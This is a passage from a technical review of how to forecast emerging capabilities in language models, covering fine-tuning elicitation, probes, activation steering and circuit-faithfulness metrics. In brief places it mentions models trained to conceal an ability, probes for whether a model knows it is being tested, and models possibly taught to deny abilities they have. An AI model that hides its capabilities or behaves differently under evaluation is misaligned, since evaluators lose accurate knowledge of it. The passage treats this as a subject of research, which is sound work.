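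A developer can reduce this risk by first training a small model on the new text. Snell and colleagues did something similar with a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on a different data mixture. Using small models, they correctly predicted that the second version would rise above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, with both losses measured on the same separate text.

The random seed used in training adds more uncertainty. The forecasts for each version of OpenLLaMA used checkpoints from one training run of the small model, but Baherwani and colleagues found that the same ability can appear at very different times in runs that differ only in their seed. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) forecasts the timing separately for each run, but only in small models.

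### Hidden capabilities in image generators

Changing a model's activations or prompt does not change its weights, so it cannot teach the model a skill the way fine-tuning can. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used such changes to find out when small image generators first became able to combine two concepts. They trained the generators on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for a small blue circle, which was not in the training data. The prompts gave size and colour as numbers, not words.

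The researchers trained five generators that differed only in their random seed. With normal instructions, some of them drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. Two interventions got all five to draw them from about 6,000 steps. In one, the researchers added or subtracted the component for a concept, such as blue, in the model's internal representation of the instruction. In the other, which they call overprompting, they asked for a stronger blue than they wanted, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

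Neither intervention worked much before 6,000 steps, so both depended on something the model had already learned. The researchers also inserted the part of the finished model that processes instructions into earlier checkpoints, and those from about 6,000 steps onward could then draw small blue circles. The ability to draw the circles seems to have formed first, and the successful models spent the next 2,000 steps or so learning to connect it to the instruction.

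The gap can be much longer. In a test on photographs of faces, Park and colleagues withheld pictures of women wearing hats from the training data. Changing the model's activations began to produce such pictures after about 500,000 training steps, but normal instructions still could not after 2 million. An evaluator who warned that the ability would appear in ordinary use would have been wrong, though the warning would have been correct for a user who could change the activations.

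Language models also turn an instruction into activations and compute an output from them, so they could have abilities that their prompts do not yet trigger. But the circle experiment was much simpler than tests of dangerous capabilities. It had two concepts with two values each, the researchers knew which component represented blue, and a classifier could easily check the picture. An evaluator looking for a hazardous skill might not know which activations to change. Researchers can also make colour values more extreme by a known amount, which has no exact equivalent in a written prompt. Combining a known size with a known colour requires neither new facts nor a long series of correct steps.

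The closest counterpart in language models is an experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, in which an earlier checkpoint succeeded when given attention patterns from a later one. On one task, an attention head attended heavily to the wrong person's name in the earlier checkpoint and mostly to the right name in the later one. The intervention therefore supplied something that only the later checkpoint had learned. Overprompting used nothing from a later checkpoint, so it is better evidence that the ability was already complete.

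Changing activations can also raise a score when the relevant knowledge is absent. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes that made their filtered biology networks answer 32 questions correctly, then applied the same changes to the rest of the test. This worked surprisingly well when the networks were given all the options at once, but not when they rated each answer separately, so the changes may only have brought out general test-taking tricks. An evaluator who used only the first format might have concluded that the networks had hidden biological knowledge.

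### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up a change that further training would have produced. The emergence law could work in either case, since it only extends a trend. But someone who says a small model "already has" the ability needs to show that the ability did not come from fine-tuning.

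The type of training alone does not establish whether a capability was drawn out or newly created. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between making accessible behaviour more likely and expanding what behaviour is accessible to the model. Training on good demonstrations can give a model behaviour that it would not have produced by itself. If the developer keeps the model close to its original version, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and a program rewards the better ones, may just make existing behaviour more frequent.

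For some safety decisions, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. If a few hundred examples are enough to make a model with published weights dangerous, anyone who has those examples can misuse it. The distinction matters more when the developer keeps the weights private and wants to know what the next model will do without fine-tuning.

#### Learning speed and amount of data

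If one model learns a task from 100 examples and another needs 100,000, the first probably had more of the ability to begin with. But fine-tuning can also quickly teach a model something simple, such as always giving the most common answer in the training examples, which can score 2.6% on GSM8K. Snell and colleagues allowed for such gains by letting the floor $B$ rise after fine-tuning.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that neither accuracy, loss curves nor the number of examples needed cleanly separates revealing from teaching. It proposes measuring how much predictive information the model absorbs from the examples. Before training on each example, the researcher records how surprising the right answer is to the model. They add up these values and subtract the total surprise of the same answers to the final model:

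$$\text{EDL} = \sum_i \big[-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i)\big] - \sum_i \big[-\log_2 p_{\text{final}}(y_i)\big]$$

Here $p_{i-1}(y_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer to example $i$ after training on the examples before it. Guessing uniformly among four options gives a loss of two bits per question. If a model guesses on the first 20 examples and assigns probability 1 to the right answer from then on, training has given it about 40 bits of information.

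Suppose this model then answers 500 new questions correctly. Storing 500 unrelated answers would take 1,000 bits, so the model cannot have learned them all from 40 bits of training, and most of them must already have been stored in it. This reasoning fails if one short rule gives all the answers, because 40 bits may be enough to teach the rule. Showing that fine-tuning revealed a body of facts is therefore easier than showing that it revealed a general method.

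The size of the weight change is another clue to whether fine-tuning draws out a skill or teaches a new one. Snell and colleagues used LoRA, a restricted form of fine-tuning, at its most restrictive setting, which leaves about 6,000 adjustable numbers instead of 9 million in a 3,000-by-3,000 weight matrix. This moved the threshold on MMLU about as far as full fine-tuning did. The threshold hardly moved when they removed the worked examples from the prompt, or when they left the weights unchanged and trained a short block of numbers placed before the prompt. A simple change to the weights was enough to move the threshold, but thousands of numbers per matrix could still hold a newly taught skill.

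#### Testing on something the training did not contain

An evaluator can also fine-tune a model on some facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from the first set. If the score on the second set rises, the training must have made existing knowledge easier to use. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduced datasets for distinguishing hidden knowledge from removed knowledge and tested several unlearning methods. When the facts came from the model's original training and the model still did well on other tasks after unlearning, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, for every method tested.

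Training on unrelated data is an even stricter test. If a model regains an ability after training on unrelated text, the text cannot have taught it that ability. O'Brien and colleagues exposed the suppressed biology knowledge this way, using encyclopedia articles. If the ability does not return, the evaluator learns much less, because unrelated text may undo a suppression, but there is little reason to expect it to supply a missing component or teach an unfamiliar answer format. Most weakly present capabilities would probably need some relevant examples.

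#### Models known to lack or have the ability

An evaluator can find out how much an elicitation method teaches by trying it on a model that lacks the ability. The best available examples are the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. For the strictest version, a program removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list based on papers about hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, many of them harmless. The model still trained on 550 billion tokens, as many as the unfiltered one, and its general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

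These networks resisted 10,000 steps of further training, which made two passes through 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, or about 300 million tokens. Several hundred steps are usually enough to undo earlier methods of suppressing knowledge. So if a similar network recovers this kind of knowledge within a few hundred steps, it very probably had the knowledge already. That inference becomes weaker as the training gets longer. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, and 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of what the networks first trained on.

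The result may not apply to other kinds of ability either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. A skill such as planning or finding software flaws may draw on so much of the training text that no one could remove it cleanly, which would leave no otherwise similar model known to lack the skill. Better filters may help with factual knowledge. Barez and colleagues describe a follow-up that removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. It did less damage to other abilities and became more effective as models grew, over a hundredfold range of scale.

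Researchers can also test elicitation methods on models they have trained to conceal an ability. Because they know the ability is there, they can count how often a method misses it. But these models have a complete mechanism that they have learned not to use, and a method that gets them to use it may still fail to draw out an ability that is only partly formed.

When fine-tuning fails to draw out an ability, the model may lack it or may be hard to fine-tune. According to Barez and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss models are much harder to fine-tune than comparable open models, and OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained them. An evaluator who gets no result from such a model should first check that the same procedure can draw out an ability the model is known to have.

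## Reading information that the output does not show

Fine-tuning a model can teach it the ability an evaluator is testing for. A probe avoids this problem because it reads the model's activations without changing the model. But the probe is also trained on examples, so it may learn something the model has not.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose an evaluator wants to find out whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They run the model on a few thousand labelled statements and record the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token before the answer. If these activations are a list $h$ of 4,000 numbers, a linear probe has 4,000 weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and it computes

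$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

A program adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The probe only adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it has little capacity to solve the task by itself.

A probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 statements, including a random one. Its score on the training examples is therefore uninformative, and researchers have to test it on new statements. Information may be readable at some layers and tokens but not at others, so they usually train a separate probe for each. If they report only the best probe, they should choose it without looking at the test scores, or luck will inflate the result.

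Barez and colleagues point out that a high probe score shows only that the information can be decoded. Later layers may never use it. A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form too complex for the probe to read.

### Features that form while loss is flat

The clearest evidence that probes can detect progress before behaviour improves comes from small networks. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), Naidu, Wang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on ten tasks. The tasks were adding and multiplying binary numbers, taking a majority of several majorities, finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, scheduling activities that do not overlap, and five graph problems, such as finding the shortest path. Every task has a textbook algorithm, so the researchers could list the intermediate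 results that a network might need.

On six of the tasks, loss fell only slightly over a wide range of training compute and then steeply, so exact-match scoring did not cause the jump.

The researchers then looked for the intermediate results in networks trained with different amounts of compute. For each layer and position, they trained a separate probe on 10,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others. They repeated this for comparison on a network of the same design whose weights were still random.

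In the addition task, the network reads two binary numbers, lowest bit first, and writes their sum one bit at a time. The main intermediate result is the carry. While the loss was still flat, probes could already read the carries for the first few bits more accurately than in the untrained network. Naidu and colleagues call such features quiet. They also found quiet features in multiplication, in the largest-sum task and in breadth-first search, where the feature was the queue of points still to visit. Quiet features also appeared within single training runs.

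Having the carry alone would not reduce the loss. An output bit is 1 if an odd number of three bits (the two input bits and the carry) are 1, so a network that has the carry but neither input bit cannot predict the output bit better than chance. In these networks, the next bit of the first number became readable only as loss fell. Similarly, Baherwani and colleagues found that in language models, the checkpoint before a jump mainly lacked the attention patterns that fetch the right information.

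The comparison with an untrained network is essential because a probe can calculate the carry itself. The carry into a column is 1 exactly when the sum of the previous column's two input bits, minus its output bit, is at least 1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, so it can calculate the carry whenever those three bits are readable in the activations. The probe's accuracy on the untrained network shows how well this works without any training. The comparison does not rule out that early training only made the three bits easier to read.

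#### Removing a feature

Naidu and colleagues also tested whether the networks used these features. They changed the activations by the smallest amount that made the probe's output exactly 50%:

$$h^* = h - \frac{w\cdot h + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

They compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing a random direction.

| Task | Feature removed | Normal loss | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
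|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-bit addition | Next bit of first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit addition | Next bit of first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16-bit multiplication | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Largest sum | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |
| Breadth-first search | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

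Removing the probe's direction for the carry raised the loss on 16-bit addition about 40 million times, from 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.1 × 10⁻². At that loss, the network still gave each right token a probability of about 97%, and a whole sum a little under 60%. Guessing would get all 17 bits right once in 131,072 attempts. The carry was clearly useful, but either the network had another way to obtain it or the probe's direction contained only part of it.

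In 16-bit addition, the probe could read the next bit of the first number, but removing that bit had no effect. In 32-bit addition, removing it made the network perform worse than one that gives every bit a probability of 50%. Evaluators cannot tell from a probe's score which of these results to expect.

All these networks could already do the task. A network in the flat phase cannot yet do it, so removing the carry would hardly change its loss. The experiment therefore shows that the finished network uses a carry, but not that the early carry belonged to the same mechanism. There is some reason to doubt that it did, since many quiet features became harder to read again after loss had fallen. The networks with the most training may have represented the information differently, but Naidu and colleagues did not investigate this.

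Such features do not always appear early, either. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that each variable a network needed became readable at the stage of learning that required it. A probe would therefore have given little warning in that case.

### A signal that fades before the answer

Large language models can also contain a signal that hardly affects what they write. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model could report that someone had altered its activations. While the model processed the start of a conversation, they added a pattern for a concept, such as death or music, to its middle layers. They then stopped adding it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

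The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. An evaluator who sampled answers would need roughly 39,000 from each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

The researchers used the logit lens, which feeds the activations of an intermediate layer into the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Unlike a probe, the logit lens has no weights to train, so it cannot learn the task from labels. But its percentages are only rough, because intermediate layers may not store information in the same format as the last one.

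A different prompt brought much of the signal into the output. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but to only 0.8% without one. This raised the sensitivity d′ from about 0.1 to above 2, so the document did more than increase the model's general tendency to say yes.

The effect of prompts was hard to predict, however, so an evaluator's conclusion could have depended heavily on which prompt and model they tried. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text worked better than any real document. In a 70-billion-parameter model from another family, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

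It is also unclear what ability the signal reflects. Injections barely changed how the model answered questions with obvious answers, so they did not produce a general tendency to say yes. But they shifted its answers by up to 26 percentage points on some questions that it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In the best case, the model could pick out several of nine injected concepts from a list, but never cats or bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such results show only that the injected pattern persists, not that the model recognises it as an injection.

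They did not test why the signal fades. Training after the main phase may teach models to deny having unusual abilities. In a different model, Macar and colleagues suppressed the internal directions associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, so a competing mechanism largely caused that model's low score.

### Answers that misread the activations

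A model's answer can also follow the wrong information. *Represented but misread* compares probes with answers on the same scale, d′, as Meyen and colleagues recommend for studies of unconscious perception. It covers six base models (models not yet trained as assistants) with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their later versions.

One test used negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models. Two of the models also answered perfectly, but OLMo 2's answers had a d′ of only 0.80. Apertus's had a d′ of −0.88, meaning it tended to favour "true" more strongly for false statements than for true ones. A misplaced cut-off cannot cause this, because moving the cut-off does not change the order of the statements. After fine-tuning on example conversations, d′ rose to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to the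 highest measurable value, 4.54, in Apertus, while the probes' scores stayed at the maximum throughout.

The probe itself may have contributed to this apparently successful early warning, because every statement it trained on was negated. If the model's activations showed only whether the city and country belong together, the probe could learn from the labels that a mismatch means "true". It would then score perfectly even if the model had not processed the word "not".

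Other results in the study suggest that this happened at least in part. A probe trained on plain statements ranked negated statements in the wrong order in both base models, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After fine-tuning, the probe ranked them in the right order. Copying the fine-tuned OLMo 2's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement in its answers, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement, not only how it used the representation. In Apertus, the same procedure transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement arose at the tokens after the statement.

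In a second test, the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written German texts. On short chat messages, probes had a median d′ of 1.35, while the models' answers were mostly at or below chance. But a classifier that used only word counts and no language model reached 1.73. The probes showed that the texts differed, but they gave very little evidence of what the models had learned.

### Success without learning

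Surface cues like these can make a probe appear to detect a capability in a model that has barely begun training. In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tested how well a probe could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. At each checkpoint, they used the direction between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt as the probe. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

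The probes scored about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including those near initialisation, where the weights are almost random and no model could have a concept of harm. But even a random network turns different words into different activations. If words about weapons or theft appear mostly in the harmful prompts, a probe can learn to detect those words.

When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. They also used pairs of prompts in which the harmless version kept the structure of the harmful one. On these, the score at initialisation was between 0.5 and 0.7 and mostly rose with training. Rephrasing the harmless prompts raised the early scores again, probably because the two groups now differed in style.

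Probes can mislead even without telltale words. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that if a random network is wide enough, a linear probe can recover almost any quantity that varies smoothly with the input. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network once the network had about 100 units.

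They also suggest running the prediction in reverse, from the hidden numbers to the activations. In a network with 1,024 units, the numbers explained 99% of the variation in activations after one form of training, but only about 20% with random weights, although the ordinary probe worked equally well on both. This test is useful when the quantity should dominate the representation, but less so for language models, where an answer could depend on a carry or a single fact that accounts for very little of the total variation.

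### Checking a probe's result

Barez and colleagues credit Hewitt and Liang (2019) with a check called a control task. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model cannot have learned the labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising words. If a probe scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control task, the 90% is weak evidence about the model.

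To check for surface cues, a classifier that sees only the text is better than random labels, which do not expose them. When Maruyama and Pace shuffled the labels of their training prompts, the average score fell to 0.51, as it should, but the score of 0.9 with the correct labels was still largely due to vocabulary. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) takes probes for whether a model is being tested and compares them with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens.

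Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, shows how much the choice of examples can affect when a feature seems to appear in training. In early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, one probe began to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" after 1,000 training steps. Another began to distinguish lying to protect someone from lying to humiliate them, and similar pairs built from milder words, only after about 5,000 steps.

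The first probe's accuracy also reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then barely changed, so it could not have tracked any later progress. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much noise had to be added to the activations before the probe failed. That amount kept changing during training, but much of the difference between layers arose because deeper layers have larger activations, which the same amount of noise disturbs less.

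#### Untrained networks

A probe can find information in a model's activations before the model can report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a 32-billion-parameter model's activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one it was. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model scored 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of the main training, the model reached 89.6%. An untrained network is a useful baseline for judging whether a model has learned the information that a probe finds.

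Here the readable signal did come long before the behaviour. But a probe on the untrained network already scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels, so part of the signal came from the network's design. The probe also reached its ceiling too early to predict when the model would start answering correctly. The size of the gap also depended on which layer the researchers altered. When they altered layer 6 instead of the first layer, the fully trained base model scored only 37.7%.

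#### New kinds of data

A probe that relies on surface cues should fail when those cues change. Reblitz-Richardson trained the second probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words. The probe still worked, which is better evidence of a general representation than a high score on similar sentences. In *Represented but misread*, by contrast, probes trained on newspaper articles tended to rank short chat messages in the wrong order, because features that marked AI writing in the articles marked human writing in the messages.

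The model's answers showed the same reversal. Fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, along with ordinary conversations, raised d′ to 2.18 on separate newspaper texts, but d′ on the chats was −0.58. An evaluator who had tested a probe only on news would have predicted the improvement on news but not the failure on chats.

Transfer is not conclusive either. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, probes on very wide random networks did nearly as well on new conditions as probes on trained networks. A probe can also fail to transfer because the new data differ in some irrelevant way.

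#### Intervening before the model succeeds

To show that an early feature already has an effect, researchers have to change it in the early model. Maruyama and Pace took directions from several checkpoints but added all of them to the final model. The earliest directions mostly made the model's text incoherent or failed to control how often it refused requests. Directions from about 100,000 steps onward had modest, more predictable effects. These results show which directions work in the final model, but not whether the early checkpoints used the directions found in them.

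*Represented but misread* includes a test on models that still fail. Pushing the fine-tuned models' activations along the direction that separates true from false negated statements moved their answers the right way, and by more than other directions did. Doing the same in the base models had no clear effect, which fits the idea that their answers did not use the information. But the test was weak, because even the direction along which the base models' answers naturally varied passed only one of two comparisons.

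Removing a feature from a model that performs at chance will usually reveal nothing. It would be more informative to supply what the model lacks first. For addition, researchers could take a network whose loss is still flat, give it the attention patterns of a later checkpoint, and then remove its representation of the carry. If the attention patterns improve the network's answers only when that representation is present, the representation is already a working part of the mechanism.

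## Finding circuits when the model mostly fails

A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information, but not how the model turns it into an answer. Researchers learn that by tracing the computation from prompt to answer, component by component. The standard tools for this rely on the model usually succeeding. If it mostly fails, researchers have to measure something else, and every substitute has a bias.

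### Patching one sentence

A much-studied task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers usually measure the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. A difference of 3 means the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John".

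For activation patching, the corrupted version of this prompt could have Alice give the drink, so that neither Mary nor John appears twice. The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns one with some of its activations replaced by those from the other. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that this works in both directions. If corrupted activations lower the logit difference on the clean prompt, the model needed the activations they replaced. If clean activations raise it on the corrupted prompt, they were enough to restore at least part of the answer.

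*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) applied this to a fully trained Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Overwriting the activations at the second "John" in three of the twelve layers lowered the model's average logit difference from 3.79 to −0.33. The model's preference for the right name therefore depended on what it had stored at that word.

Finding a whole circuit means repeating such tests across the model. The program ACDC goes through the connections between components one at a time and replaces each connection's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC leaves the connection corrupted. Otherwise it restores the original activation, and the restored connections form the circuit. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept about 4% of the 80,581 connections for a simple copying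 task. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once.

ACDC compares the circuit's output with the full model's output rather than the right answer. Researchers can run it on a model that fails at a task, but the result is a circuit for whatever the model does instead. Most researchers avoid studying models on tasks they fail. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, for example, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested each model only on tasks it did reasonably well.

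### Dividing by a number close to zero

Researchers test a finished circuit by corrupting everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. They usually apply the faithfulness ratio to the circuit as a whole:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here $m$ is a score such as the average logit difference, and "ablated" means that every connection carries corrupted activations. A perfect circuit again gets 1 and a useless one gets 0.

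Suppose a circuit reproduces the full model perfectly, but its measured score is off by 0.04 in either direction. How much this error matters depends on the denominator, the size of the effect the circuit should explain.

| Denominator | Faithfulness of a perfect circuit |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 to 1.80 |

Using more prompts reduces the error, but measuring a weak effect precisely takes a great many. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, about 45 prompts are enough to estimate an average effect of 3.0 with a standard error of 10% of that average. Estimating an average effect of 0.05 with the same relative precision would take 160,000 prompts.

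*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) reports cases from a small Llama model answering single MMLU questions. The score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question, the model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and a circuit that scored 0.10 got a faithfulness of 2.15. On another, the model scored higher on the corrupted prompt (0.39) than on the original (0.17). A circuit that scored lower than both (0.09) got a faithfulness of 1.32, which looks like a fairly good result.

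Their alternative divides the gap between the circuit and the full model by the same denominator and subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum of 0. The first of these circuits then scores 0 and the second 0.68. This prevents absurd values, but weak effects remain a problem. With a denominator of 0.05, an error of 0.04 lowers a perfect circuit's score from 1 to 0.2. Because errors in either direction lower the score, averaging over many questions does not cancel them out.

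The faithfulness ratio can also mislead when its denominator is large. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of same-sized circuits found by the same method, and reports that the worse circuit sometimes has the better faithfulness. In one group of these pairs, choosing the circuit with the better faithfulness lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

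### Substitutes and their biases

The simplest substitute is to skip the division and report the gap between the circuit's score and the full model's. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used this gap in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* to investigate extreme faithfulness scores. For one sentence, adding connections to a circuit moved its faithfulness from within 0.27 of perfect to about 80 away. They found that such values usually came from a denominator near zero, and that the gap tended to be smaller on those sentences. But the gap makes every circuit for a weak behaviour look good. If the full effect is 0.05, a circuit that does nothing misses by only 0.05. Researchers who report the gap should therefore also report it for an empty circuit and for random circuits of the same size.

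The choice between probabilities and logits also matters. At one early checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Dahiya and Blondin measured an average probability of 2.4% for the wrong name and 1.2% for the right one. The difference of about one percentage point looks negligible, but the logit difference of −0.75 shows a clear preference of about two to one for the wrong name. However, the logit difference ignores all other tokens. The two names ranked only about 15th and 29th in the model's vocabulary on average, so this preference would rarely have affected what the model wrote.

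A researcher could also study only the prompts that the model gets right. When a model scores near chance on a multiple-choice test, most of its right answers are lucky guesses. If it knows the answers to 3% of four-option questions and guesses at the rest, about 89% of its right answers are guesses. A circuit based on all the right answers would mostly describe how the model guesses. Keeping only questions that the model also gets right in several new wordings would remove much of the luck, but it would also favour the easiest questions, which may not need the mechanism the researcher is looking for. Open-ended tasks suit this approach better because lucky successes are rare, although collecting enough real ones may take a lot of sampling.

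Finally, researchers can find a circuit in a later checkpoint that succeeds and look for its parts in an earlier one that fails. This gives them a strong effect to measure, but they will find only parts of the later mechanism. They may miss a temporary mechanism, or one that suppresses the right answer. The later circuit may also differ from the one that first produced the behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, through training. For most of that time, removing its circuit for the Mary and John task eliminated 50 to 70% of its accuracy beyond the loss from removing random components. After a final phase of training on selected data, this extra loss was only 9 to 13%.

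On most of the other tasks, the model stayed near chance until that final phase, so removing components could barely lower its measured performance. Yet the circuits for different examples of a task shared the most components at the start of training. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a capability is forming just because the same components are active in every example.

### Circuits that explain only the successes

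In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its right answers. They used the Mary and John task with GPT-2 small, which chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. They compared a circuit that other researchers had found by hand with circuits from three automated methods. When they set everything outside each circuit to its average activation, the circuits matched the model's choice on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced half of the errors.

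The handmade circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Missing the rest hardly affects its overall score, because GPT-2 is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the circuit still makes the same choice as the model on almost 99% of all prompts. If a circuit agreed with a model at the same rates on correct and incorrect answers, but the model was wrong half the time, they would match on only 57% of prompts. When a model performs near chance, errors make up half or more of the behavior a circuit has to explain, and they may be the best evidence of what limits the model's performance.

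Tasks with more errors gave mixed results. A small model that completed the documentation of Python functions was wrong on 35% of prompts. One automatically found circuit reproduced 66% of its right answers and 69% of its errors, so it described both about equally, but neither very well. On a set of hard science questions, 38% of the examples used to find a circuit for a Gemma model were errors. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones.

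Part of the difference arises because models favor their answers less strongly when they are wrong, so a small disturbance can change the answer. On the same science questions, a circuit for a Llama model preserved 80% of the model's right answers and 55% of its errors. But it preserved only 47% of the right answers that the model favored about as weakly as its errors. In a model near chance, many right answers may be just as easy to change. On the Mary and John task, the gap remained even when right answers were compared with errors that the model favored about as strongly.

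Giving errors more weight in the search helped only partly. When Zhang and colleagues made errors count for half of ACDC's objective, the share of errors that the resulting circuit reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but the share of right answers it reproduced fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Adding missing parts to the handmade circuit worked better. The 63 additions were the outputs of more attention heads at particular words. On new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors instead of 14.2%, and still matched 98.9% of the right answers. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

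Many of the recovered errors occurred because information about the object, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", interfered with heads in the handmade circuit that stop the model from copying the repeated name. The added heads carried this information, and the handmade circuit, which was designed to explain success, had left out its influence. When the researchers replaced the information with what the added heads would have read from "snack", the circuit chose the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

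### One task, several circuits

To serve as an early warning, a circuit should be recognisable across examples and specific to the capability. Li and Subramani tested both properties on six tasks and five models. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and larger processing blocks, a typical example shared 89% of its circuit with the rest of the task. But removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. When they built circuits from individual neurons, this difference rose to 29 points, but a typical example shared only 4% of its circuit with the rest of the task.

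These figures come from one method of finding circuits. Another method gave a similar pattern but different circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task had less in common than the first method's circuits for two different tasks. An evaluator who found large components of a hazardous skill in a weak model might therefore have found components that the model uses for everything. Neurons would be more specific, but the set involved might change too much between checkpoints to follow.

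Circuits can also contain different connections and do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence of words, varying only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but each worked about equally well on the other kind of word. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect a difference when there is one, since they found one in small networks trained to follow two separate rules. The result is less certain for the smallest model, which got only 30 to 67% of the answers right and differed from the others on several measures.

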